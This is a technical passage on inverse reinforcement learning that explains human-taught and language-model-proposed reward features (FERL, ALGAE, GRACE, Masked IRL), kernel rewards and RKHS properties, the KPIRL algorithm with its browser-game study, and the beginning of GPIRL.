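*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced FERL, a method in which the robot stops and asks the person to teach it the missing feature. FERL builds on the earlier work with a robot arm that learned less from pushes its features couldn't explain. Bobu and colleagues extended the method in their 2022 article.

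### Detecting an unexplained correction

The robot compares the person's push $a_H$ with $a^*$, the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the known features. Its confidence in those features is

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a^*\|^2}.$$

For example, somebody who twists a tilted cup upright also changes its height by accident. A much lighter push would have caused that change in height, so a robot with no feature for the cup's angle has low confidence. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the robot pauses and asks for a new feature. Bobu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 without much tuning.

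With this test, a robot may treat a clumsy push meant to correct a known feature as unexplained. It may also attribute a push meant to correct an unknown feature to a known one, if the push happens to change the known one efficiently. The second error is similar to the one in the earlier experiment, where the robot concluded that people were protecting the laptop instead of themselves.

### How a trace becomes a feature

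In FERL, a person teaches the robot a feature by recording feature traces, which are sequences of states along which the feature steadily decreases. The method uses traces rather than feature values because people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

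Every state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every state after it. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, therefore gives 465 ordered pairs. FERL trains a small neural network $\phi$ on these pairs. The network's probability that state $s$ has a higher value than state $s'$ is

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}},$$

and training minimises the sum of $-\log P(s \succ s')$ over all pairs in which $s$ came first.

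These pairs compare states only within a single trace. To put all the traces on one scale, FERL assumes they start at the same high value and end at the same low value. For each pair of starting states and each pair of final states, it adds the term $-\log P(s \succ s') - \log P(s' \succ s)$, which is smallest when the two values are equal. Ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equal ones, so the equal pairs get extra weight. A person who can't start at the highest value can enter a percentage instead.

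For the driver who likes speed except near police, three traces can teach the missing feature if the state includes speed. All three start with driving fast near police. One ends with driving slowly near police, one with driving fast on a clear road, and one with driving slowly on a clear road. The three endings must have equal values, so after scaling, the feature is the missing product *fast × police*, which is 1 for driving fast near police and 0 otherwise. Traces that teach only how close the police are would not help, because a weighted sum of speed and closeness to police still can't express the driver's reward.

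The constraints fix the order of the values but not their spacing. A feature whose value falls steeply near the laptop and one whose value falls gradually can satisfy the same constraints, but they lead to different rewards. The network's architecture and training determine which one it learns.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it couldn't explain. It applies the usual update for corrections, but only to the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after teaching is the new one. It then plans a new path. The 2022 article also describes a version that starts with no features. The person teaches each feature in turn and gives a few demonstrations, and maximum entropy IRL fits the weights.

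### How well people taught features

Bobu and colleagues first taught six features themselves on a real robot arm and tested each on 10,000 positions the arm could reach. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

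Irrelevant inputs were a problem here too. The full input had 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the orientation of the robot's hand. Networks trained on all 36 picked up accidental correlations, so the networks in the main results received only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. An automatic procedure chose the right input type about 85% of the time.

Next, 12 people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.0964), although the researchers don't claim the two were equally good. Participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating.

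The researchers then compared the rewards FERL learned with those from deep IRL, here a neural network trained only on demonstrations using the maximum entropy method. When one feature was missing, deep IRL also received the known features.

| Features taught | By whom | Accuracy of FERL's reward compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| The one missing feature | Experts | Better |
| The one missing feature | Study participants | Better |
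| All features | Experts | Better |
| All features | Study participants | No significant difference |

Deep IRL received up to 10 demonstrations when one feature was missing, and up to 30 when the reward had to be learned from scratch. In the hardest of these tasks, with three features, FERL used up to 10 traces per feature and three demonstrations. Deep IRL always had expert demonstrations from the real robot, so FERL's results in the second and last rows are better than they look. However, experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that FERL used to weight the participants' features. The true rewards were weighted sums of the taught features, so FERL's linear reward already had the right form.

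### Why demonstrations teach features poorly

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why demonstrations are a poor source of features. A demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how to trade them off. It mostly visits good states, so it gives little information about the states the person wants to avoid. It is also evidence only about the total reward of a path, while a trace orders the individual states along the path.

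The lack of data about avoided states is also why automatic selection could miss *fast × police*. A trace for that feature starts in the situation the driver avoids.

Traces cannot replace demonstrations, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as purely supplementary, because the robot needs other feedback to learn how the feature should affect the reward.

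The main objection to asking a person is that they must notice what is missing and be able to demonstrate it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL) argues that people who have just corrected a robot know what they were trying to fix. That is plausible, but the user study did not test it, because the researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them pictures of one during training. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and that rules with sharp boundaries may be cumbersome to teach. FERL also has no step for rejecting a badly taught feature. The researchers suggest displaying the learned feature so the person can decide whether to keep it.

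*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that itself detects which features the demonstrations covered too little, names them in plain language and requests demonstrations that target them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones. But a robot can name a feature only if it already has some representation of it, so the method helps more with neglected features than with unknown ones.

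### Features written by a language model

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, get the missing feature from a language model instead. Their system, ALGAE, repeats these steps:

1. Plan the best path under the current reward.
2. Give the language model the demonstration and the planned path as lists of numbers, along with a description of the task, the objects present and the known features. Ask for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
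3. Ask the model for code that computes this feature from the recorded state.
4. Add the feature to the list and refit the weights by maximum entropy IRL.
5. Plan again, and stop if the new path is close enough to the demonstration.

The loop closely resembles MMPBoost. MMPBoost's decision trees may use any measurement that happens to differ between the expert's path and the planner's, whereas a language model is more likely to pick something a person would care about, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop.

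Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested ALGAE on small grid worlds and a simulated robot arm. The table gives results after the relevant object had moved to a new place, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
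| Stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Water (grid) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Table (arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup angle (arm) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Person (arm) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Without the demonstration, the language model tended to list many irrelevant features, which explains much of ALGAE's advantage. On three tasks with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, ALGAE also did better than a reward written entirely by the model. On the simulated arm, though, its scores were well short of perfect in three of the four cases, and it did no better than the model-written reward for distance from the person.

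Nobody checked the proposed features directly. In the simulations, the program chose when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge the robot's behaviour instead. The prompts narrowed the search considerably. The prompt for the arm included the coordinates of only two objects, the person and the laptop, and the detail that the robot was carrying a fragile cup that might slip.

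*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which again relies on a person. It edits features in response to spoken or written corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction and writes a new one if they don't. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. FLEX still uses demonstrations to set the weights. ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 1.00 in a grid-world test that needed only an addition, but 0.59 in one that needed a broader feature. If the model misinterprets a correction, the person can see the resulting behaviour and correct it again.

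### Programs scored against the data

A language model can also write the entire reward as a program, which needn't be a weighted sum. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) generates a set of such programs and scores each one by how well it gives high values to expert states and low values to others. The language model then rewrites each program using examples that the program scored wrongly, and GRACE keeps the best programs for the next round. GRACE can also train an agent on the current best reward and add the agent's behaviour to the non-expert data. An agent rewarded for speed alone would soon drive fast past police, providing examples missing from the demonstrations.

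The check is therefore automatic, and a person can read the final program. On the BabyAI maze tasks, agents trained on a single GRACE reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task to GAIL's 2,000, but its programs read a grid that already listed each object's type and colour, while GAIL's reward model worked from images. GRACE did worse than GAIL on a simulated humanoid, which Sapora and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reasoning over long lists of numbers in text.

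### Marking what doesn't matter

Language models can also help with distractors. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, train a neural network reward on demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". For each pair, GPT-4o marks every number in the robot's state as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds a penalty to the usual IRL objective:

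$$\lambda\sum_{s}\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. The penalty discourages the reward from changing when an irrelevant number changes. If a driver slows down for police at night, the penalty could separate the effect of police from that of headlights, which more demonstrations from the same streets could not do.

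Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm whose state has 19 numbers. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked poorly with the language model's masks, because the network can't use a wrongly deleted number at all, whereas the penalty only discourages the network from using it.

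The masks contain mistakes. In a test on six simple preferences with clear instructions, the model kept every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed about 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of those it kept were irrelevant. Having GPT-5 first clarify the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path reduced the irrelevant share to about 30% but did not recover the missed numbers.

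On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the language model's masks reduced regret by 44.8% compared with using no mask. Correct masks reduced it by 59.4%, so errors in the language model's masks made the reduction smaller.

### New concepts from the same sensors

A person or a language model can supply a missing combination of measurements, even one that nobody thought of when designing the robot, but neither can supply a missing measurement. A language model may well suggest that a driver slows down because of police, but its code has to compute the distance to them from something the car records. If the car records only its speed, no code can do this. A person's traces can't make up for the missing measurement either.

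Peng and colleagues build this limit into their prompt for Spot by instructing the model to use only the listed positions and rotations. Those lists depended on earlier choices too, because separate software found, named and located the objects in Spot's camera images. A camera may therefore record something that the state leaves out, and better detection software can then add it without a new sensor. If the camera doesn't record the police either, the designer can still learn from the language model's guess what the car needs to detect.

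## Kernel rewards and what makes a kernel non-degenerate

Boosting, tree-building and language models all produce an explicit list of features. A kernel lets a learner use every combination of a certain kind, even infinitely many, without writing any of them down. It is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature lists:

$$k(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

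Here $x$ and $x'$ hold the base features of two state-action pairs. The learner only computes the left-hand side.

For the driver who likes speed except near police, let $x_1$ be speed and $x_2$ the presence of police. The quadratic kernel $(1 + x\cdot x')^2$ is the inner product of feature lists of the form

$$\phi(x) = \left(1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2\right),$$

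and the last entry is the product that the linear reward lacked. With more inputs, the savings are large. For Ant, the simulated robot with 27 state variables, the cubic kernel $(1+x\cdot x')^3$ covers a constant and all 4,059 products of up to three variables, but computing it takes only an inner product of 27 numbers and a cube.

The Gaussian kernel goes further:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

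It is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale $\ell$. With a single input, the series for the exponential function gives its features:

$$\phi_n(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n!}}\left(\frac{x}{\ell}\right)^n e^{-x^2/(2\ell^2)}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

This list never ends, but the kernel adds up all of its products in one short formula.

The Gram matrix $K$ of a finite set of inputs contains the kernel value for each pair of inputs. A symmetric function is a valid kernel if all its Gram matrices are positive semidefinite, meaning they have no negative eigenvalues.

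### The rewards a kernel can express

Each kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the reward class of a kernel method. It contains all weighted sums of similarities to fixed points $x_i$,

$$R(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

and the limits of such sums. The inner product of the functions $k(x,\cdot)$ and $k(x',\cdot)$ in this space is $k(x,x')$. It follows that $R(x) = \langle R, k(x,\cdot)\rangle$, so the reward is still linear, but in a feature that is itself a whole function.

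In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) use kernel rewards to model large populations in which each agent responds to the population as a whole. They point out that rewards built from finitely many points $x_i$ are ordinary linear rewards, with the similarities to those points as features. Their guarantee still assumes that the true reward lies in the RKHS, just as Abbeel and Ng's assumes that it is linear in the chosen features.

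The norm of a reward measures its complexity:

$$\|R\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

It limits how much the reward can differ between two situations:

$$|R(x)-R(x')| \le \|R\|\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}$$

The square root is small when the situations are similar, so a reward with a small norm must give them similar values. Penalising the norm therefore favours rewards that change gradually.

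The representer theorem shows that a reward with an infinite feature list can be learned with finitely many weights. Suppose a learner minimises an error that depends only on the reward's values at $N$ points, plus a penalty that increases with the reward's norm. The best reward is then a weighted sum of similarities to those $N$ points. LORIA's *Regularized learning in RKHS and the representer theorem* proves this by splitting a candidate reward into two parts, one made of similarities to the points and one orthogonal to those similarities. The orthogonal part's value at each point $x_i$ is its inner product with $k(x_i,\cdot)$, which is zero. It therefore leaves the error unchanged and only adds to the norm, so the best reward doesn't include it.

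In ordinary regression, the $N$ points are the training data. An IRL learner compares the expert with other policies, so its error usually also depends on the reward in situations the expert avoided. The sum then has to include the situations those other policies reach.

Other conditions on the solution can add points to the kernel sum. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021) used kernels to learn a value function and required the resulting controller to always reach its target. They enforced this condition on a grid, so their sum has one term for each recorded state and one for each grid point. In a task where a person moved to a target while avoiding penalised areas, four demonstrations gave 44 recorded states and the 10-by-10 grid added 100 points, for a total of 144 terms.

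### The driver's reward as a sum of similarities

A length scale $\ell$ of about 0.85 makes the Gaussian kernel equal 0.5 at distance 1. Two situations that differ only in speed, or only in the presence of police, then have a similarity of 0.5. If they differ in both, their similarity is 0.25.

| Situation | Similarity to fast, no police | Similarity to fast, police | Similarity to slow, no police | Similarity to slow, police | Weight | Reward |
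|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no police | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8/3 | 1 |
| Fast, police | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | -8/3 | -1 |
| Slow, no police | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | -4/3 | 0 |
| Slow, police | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4/3 | 0 |

The middle four columns form the Gram matrix, and solving $K\alpha = R$ gives the weights. For driving fast with no police nearby, for example, the sum is

$$\tfrac83\cdot1 - \tfrac83\cdot0.5 - \tfrac43\cdot0.5 + \tfrac43\cdot0.25 = 1.$$

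The other rows work out exactly too, although nobody supplied the product of speed and police.

A linear kernel with a constant, $1 + x\cdot x'$, cannot do this. Its Gram matrix for the four situations has rank 3, because the kernel corresponds to the three features of the original linear reward.

The Gaussian reward also assigns values to speeds the table doesn't contain. On a clear road, half of the fast speed gets 0.56, twice the fast speed gets 0.63 and three times gets 0.08. Far from all the points in the sum, every similarity is close to zero, and so is the reward. This may be wrong for a driver who would enjoy going even faster, but making the reward grow in proportion to speed, as a linear reward does, is also a guess. Tesfazgi and colleagues found the same limit in a test problem with a quadratic true value function. The contours of their learned function agreed with the true ones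 only where they had data.

The weights in the table come from the true rewards, which an IRL method doesn't have access to. They show that the reward class contains the driver's reward, but they don't show that a learner will find it. A penalty on the norm may even push a learner towards another reward, because the squared norm of the driver's reward is 16/3, three times that of a reward that favours speed everywhere.

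### Non-degenerate, universal and strictly positive definite

The difference between the linear and Gaussian kernels concerns their eigenvalues. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, call a function $e$ an eigenfunction of a kernel, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$\int k(x,x')\,e(x)\,d\mu(x) = \lambda\,e(x'),$$

where the measure $\mu$ describes how common each input is. Under mild conditions, Mercer's theorem rebuilds the kernel from these parts:

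$$k(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\,e_i(x)\,e_i(x')$$

The functions $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,e_i$ therefore serve as features, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of features the kernel needs. Rasmussen and Williams call a kernel degenerate if it has finitely many non-zero eigenvalues, and non-degenerate otherwise. Linear and polynomial kernels on a finite number of base features are degenerate, because each is equivalent to a finite feature list. The Gaussian kernel is non-degenerate, so no finite feature list is equivalent to it.

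With a degenerate kernel, more data eventually stops improving the fit. Rasmussen and Williams note that the fit should converge to the best least-squares approximation the kernel's features allow. For the driver and the linear kernel, that approximation is the earlier fit, which gives a reward of 0.5 on a clear road and -0.5 near police at any speed.

Being non-degenerate and being able to represent any reward are different properties of a kernel. A kernel is universal if weighted sums of kernel functions can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain to any accuracy. Tesfazgi and colleagues rely on this property. A kernel is strictly positive definite if its Gram matrix is invertible for every finite set of distinct inputs, which lets these sums take any chosen values at those inputs.

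To see how the properties differ, we can let speed and closeness to police each take any value from 0 to 1. The four situations are then the corners of a square.

| Kernel | Non-degenerate | Universal | Invertible Gram matrix for the four situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with a constant | No | No | No |
| Quadratic with a constant | No | No | Yes |
| Gaussian on speed alone | Yes | No | No |
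| Gaussian on speed plus Gaussian on closeness | Yes | No | No |
| Gaussian on speed and closeness together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Although the quadratic kernel is degenerate, it can express the driver's reward exactly. Its six features are enough for four situations but not for every finite set of points in the square. The Gaussian kernel on speed alone has infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues and still gives driving fast the same reward near police as on a clear road.

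The sum of two Gaussian kernels uses both inputs and is non-degenerate, but it also fails. As Rasmussen and Williams explain, adding kernels on separate inputs gives functions of the form $f_1(\text{speed}) + f_2(\text{closeness})$. Each part can be as wiggly as the data require, but the gain from speeding cannot depend on how close the police are. Multiplying the kernels lets the inputs interact, and the product of the two Gaussians is the joint Gaussian kernel in the last row.

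Strict positive definiteness doesn't guarantee universality. One can alter a Gaussian kernel so that all its functions average zero over the square. These functions can still take any values at finitely many points, so the kernel is strictly positive definite, but they cannot approximate a reward that equals 1 everywhere.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the Gram matrix of all $N$ inputs fully determines the kernel. The kernel has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, so every kernel on these inputs, including the Gaussian, is degenerate by the strict definition. If the Gram matrix is invertible, the kernel can express every reward on the inputs, just as a method with a separate reward for each state-action pair can. Many of these rewards explain the same behaviour, and the kernel's norm makes some preferable to others.

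### Matching an expert through similarities

Feature matching carries over to kernels directly. A policy's feature expectations become a function,

$$\mu_k(\pi) = \sum_x \rho_\pi(x)\,k(x,\cdot),$$

where $\rho_\pi(x)$ is the visitation count of the state-action pair with base features $x$. The return is $V(\pi) = \langle R, \mu_k(\pi)\rangle$. Nobody can store infinitely many feature totals, but the distance between two policies needs only their visitation counts and the Gram matrix. If $d = \rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_\pi$, then

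$$\|\mu_k(\pi_E)-\mu_k(\pi)\|^2 = \sum_{x,x'} d(x)\,d(x')\,k(x,x') = d^\top K d.$$

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy (usually for probabilities instead of discounted counts). It is the largest difference in return that any reward with a norm of at most 1 could produce. For a reward with a larger norm, the bound grows in proportion:

$$|V(\pi_E)-V(\pi)| \le \|R\|\,\|\mu_k(\pi_E)-\mu_k(\pi)\|$$

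Multiplying out $d^\top K d$ gives the total similarity within the expert's visits, plus the total within the learner's, minus twice the total between them. A program can estimate all three from recorded trajectories.

In the earlier example, a driver who sped only near police had the same linear feature totals as one who sped only on a clear road. With police nearby half the time and $\gamma=0.9$, their visitation counts in the order of the table are $(0,5,5,0)$ and $(5,0,0,5)$. Under the Gaussian kernel, the total similarity within each driver's visits is 62.5, and the total between them is 50. The squared distance is therefore $62.5 + 62.5 - 100 = 25$, and the distance is 5. Multiplying by the norm of the driver's reward, about 2.31, gives a bound of 11.5 on the difference in return, which is actually 10. Under the linear kernel the distance is zero, so it does not distinguish the best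 driver from the worst.

An invertible Gram matrix also makes matching more demanding, because the distance is zero only when the learner's visitation counts equal the expert's exactly. Approximate matching allows small differences, and the kernel determines which differences count as small.

### The kernel projection algorithm

Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distance into an algorithm called KPIRL. It is Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm with visitation counts in place of feature totals and the Gram matrix in every inner product. The weights in each round are the remaining gap in visitation counts, $\alpha = \rho_E - \bar\rho$, where $\rho_E$ contains the expert's estimated counts and $\bar\rho$ is the point that the algorithm moves towards them. The reward is $R = K\alpha$. If the optimal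 policy for this reward has the counts $\rho$, the update becomes

$$\bar\rho \leftarrow \bar\rho + \frac{(\rho-\bar\rho)^\top K(\rho_E-\bar\rho)}{(\rho-\bar\rho)^\top K(\rho-\bar\rho)}\,(\rho-\bar\rho)$$

The loop stops when the kernel distance between $\rho_E$ and $\bar\rho$ is at most $\epsilon$. With the plain inner product as the kernel, the loop is the original algorithm.

The reward $K\alpha$ is higher for situations similar to those the expert visits more often than the learner does, and lower for situations similar to those the learner visits more often. Suppose the learner starts as the driver who speeds only near police. The gap is $(5,-5,-5,5)$, and multiplying it by the Gaussian Gram matrix gives the reward $(1.25,-1.25,-1.25,1.25)$. The best policy for this reward speeds on a clear road and slows down near police, so the learner matches the expert after one round. With the linear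 kernel, the initial distance is zero, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns the starting policy, which is the worst possible one.

The reward that produced the match is a multiple of the one that boosting found after one round, not the driver's own. The algorithm may not select the true reward even when the reward class contains it.

Abbeel and Ng's limit on the number of rounds grows with the number of features, so it would be useless with infinitely many features. Rucker and colleagues avoid this by requiring the states to have only a finite number $N$ of distinct feature vectors. All the rewards the algorithm can produce then lie in a space with at most $N$ dimensions, so the original argument applies with $N$ in place of the number of features. They outline this argument but don't formally prove it. Continuous quantities have to be divided into intervals to keep $N$ finite,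 and the limit can be very loose when $N$ is large.

Rucker and colleagues require only that the kernel be "positive definite", by which they mean that its Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues. Degenerate kernels meet this condition, and the performance guarantee covers the rewards in the chosen kernel's RKHS, however small that space is.

Like its linear predecessor, KPIRL returns a collection of rewards, and a mixture of their optimal policies approximates the expert. To choose one reward, Rucker and colleagues take the one whose optimal policy comes closest to the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021) also uses KPIRL and selects a reward the same way. The selected policy may be some distance from the expert, since the guarantee applies to the mixture.

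Rucker and colleagues compared KPIRL with the linear algorithm on random grid worlds. The features described each cell's row and column, so a linear reward could only add a row effect to a column effect. The test rewards were designed to be nonlinear in these features and, as expected, KPIRL lost less of the optimal value than the linear method. It typically came about 5% behind the Gaussian-process method introduced in Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, but ran much faster on larger grids. Each cell's reward was drawn independently of its neighbours', so the test measures which rewards the methods can express more than how well similarity helps them generalise.

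KPIRL's speed on grids of a few hundred cells is weak evidence that it would be fast on large maps. The size of the Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is why Ratliff and colleagues warn that kernels can need a lot of memory and computation. For Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells, the matrix has about 268 million entries and takes up 2.1 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. For a map with a million distinct cells, it would take up 8 terabytes. A program can recompute similarities instead of storing them, but that takes extra time in every round.

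### Using a kernel reward to teach people

Rucker and colleagues developed KPIRL to find out whether a reward learned from an expert can help other people perform better. Participants played a 15-second browser game in which they touched targets with the mouse cursor to earn points. Targets appeared at random, about five per second, and vanished after one second. The researchers measured performance by the number of targets touched, but told players only to earn as many points as possible.

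The researchers first recorded two people playing with every target worth one point. One touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and the other touched 20 and 21. KPIRL then learned two rewards from each player. The inputs were whether the player touched a target, where on the screen it was, and the cursor's speed, direction and acceleration at that moment, which gave 3,456 combinations. The researchers used a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.6. They chose kernels partly because they had struggled to design features that gave sensible linear rewards.

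New players then had one ordinary game and one in which a learned reward set the value of each target, shown by how much of its centre was filled in. A control group played with one-point targets both times. The table shows the average number of targets touched in the second game, with p-values for the comparison with the control group:

| Source of the reward | First experiment | p | Second experiment | p |
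|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorer, reward 1 | 35.1 | 0.035 | 33.4 | 0.374 |
| High scorer, reward 2 | 33.6 | 0.088 | 33.7 | 0.365 |
| Low scorer, reward 1 | 33.0 | 0.724 | 35.1 | 0.034 |
| Low scorer, reward 2 | 30.0 | 0.162 | 33.0 | 0.279 |
| Control | 31.9 | | 33.1 | |

The first experiment analysed 1,078 players but assigned them to groups by recruitment batch. The second analysed 2,021 and assigned them at random. The first reward learned from the high scorer improved performance significantly in the first experiment but not in the second. In the second, the only significant improvement came from a reward learned from the low scorer, which the researchers had expected to make players worse. Correcting for all four tests would raise its p-value to 0.136. Rucker and colleagues conclude that learned rewards can improve human performance, but the effects are small and no reward had a significant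 effect in both experiments.

The surprising reward has a plausible explanation. In simulation, its optimal policy touched targets more often than either expert did, so it was a poor match for the low scorer from whom the reward was learned. Before showing the rewards to players, the researchers also raised negative values to zero, capped the highest 3% and smoothed sudden changes, so the rewards were no longer guaranteed to produce expert-like behaviour. No group played with a linear reward, so the experiment is not evidence that the kernel helped.

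### The choices that remain

A kernel removes the need to choose combinations of base features, but a person still has to choose the base features, the similarity measure and the length scale. The University of Toronto's *The Kernel Cookbook* says the kernel almost entirely determines how a Gaussian-process model generalises. It leaves the choice of kernel to the person who knows the problem.

A long length scale alone can bring back the failure of the linear reward. Suppose a learner could see the driver's four true rewards and fitted them by least squares, with a penalty of 0.25 times the squared norm. With a similarity of 0.5 at distance 1, the fitted gain from speeding is 0.5 on a clear road and -0.5 near police. A longer length scale that raises the similarity to 0.9 shrinks these gains to 0.04 and -0.04. The fitted reward then depends almost entirely on whether police are near, even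 though the Gram matrix is still invertible and the kernel is still universal. More data can correct this, but slowly, because the product of speed and police has a small eigenvalue when the length scale is long. Rasmussen and Williams point out that a learner picks up such parts of a function only once it has enough data relative to the noise.

A very short length scale causes the opposite problem. Each situation counts as similar only to itself, so the learner can't apply what it learns at one speed to slightly higher speeds.

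The units of the inputs also matter. If the car records speed in kilometres per hour and the presence of police as 0 or 1, a difference of 2 km/h counts for more than the arrival of a police car. Rasmussen and Williams describe kernels with a separate length scale for each input, which corrects such imbalances. A very long scale can nearly remove the influence of an irrelevant input. Someone still has to set these scales or find a way to learn them. Rucker and colleagues adjusted their similarity measure by hand, for instance so that moments without a touch were equally far from every kind of touch.

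No similarity measure can make up for a missing measurement, because two situations with identical base features get the same reward under any kernel.

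## Kernel and neural-network methods and their results

Rucker and colleagues set their kernel's length scale by hand. An older method, GPIRL (Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning), learns each feature's scale from the demonstrations. Levine and colleagues published GPIRL in 2011, a year after FIRL. Unlike FIRL, it does not assume that the expert acts optimally.

### A prior on rewards and a likelihood for actions

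A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance of each pair of values. Under this distribution, very similar situations are unlikely to have very different rewards.

In ordinary regression, the learner sees noisy values of the function. An IRL learner sees only actions, so GPIRL also needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. It uses the maximum entropy model:

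$$P(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value $V$ of the next state. Better actions are more likely, but mistakes remain possible. GPIRL then looks for the rewards $u$ at a chosen set of points, and the kernel parameters $\theta$, that maximise

$$\sum_{i,t}\big(Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})-V(s_{i,t})\big)\;-\;\tfrac12 u^\top K^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K|\;+\;\log P(\theta),$$

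where $K$ is the Gram matrix of those points. The sum is the log-probability of the expert's actions. The next term is half the squared RKHS norm of the reward, so it penalises sharp changes between similar situations. The term with $\log|K|$ penalises kernels that treat every situation as different from every other.

The kernel is a Gaussian with a relevance weight $\lambda_j$ for each feature:

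$$k(x,x') = \beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big)$$

A low weight works like a long length scale, so the reward can hardly depend on that feature. Suppose the car of the driver who likes speed except near police also records whether the radio is on, which makes eight situations. Let $\beta=1$, keep the similarity at 0.5 for a difference in speed or police, and set all eight rewards to their true values. If lowering the radio's weight raises the similarity between situations that differ only in the radio from 0.5 to 0.9, these rewards become about 33 times as probable under the Gaussian process. The fit to the expert's actions stays the same because the rewards do, so learning favors the lower weight on the radio.

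This incentive has no limit, because when the radio's weight is zero, two situations that differ only in the radio become the same point, the determinant of $K$ drops to zero and the objective goes to infinity. Levine and colleagues prevent this by treating the points' positions as slightly noisy and by penalising kernels under which one point's reward determines another's. They also subtract $\sum_j\log(\lambda_j+1)$, which favours having few relevant features. The objective can have several local optima, so they restart the search a few times from random values.

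One length scale per feature suits rewards that change gradually. For penalties that start abruptly at some distance, a variant of the kernel passes each feature through an S-shaped curve whose centre and steepness are also learned, so that differences near the threshold count more than differences elsewhere. In FIRL, someone must choose such thresholds in advance.

### Inducing points make the reward finite-rank

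Inverting $K$ takes time proportional to the cube of its size, and GPIRL does it in every round. It therefore learns rewards directly at only $n$ situations, called inducing points, and fills in the rest with the Gaussian process's mean prediction:

$$R(x) = k_u(x)^\top K^{-1}u$$

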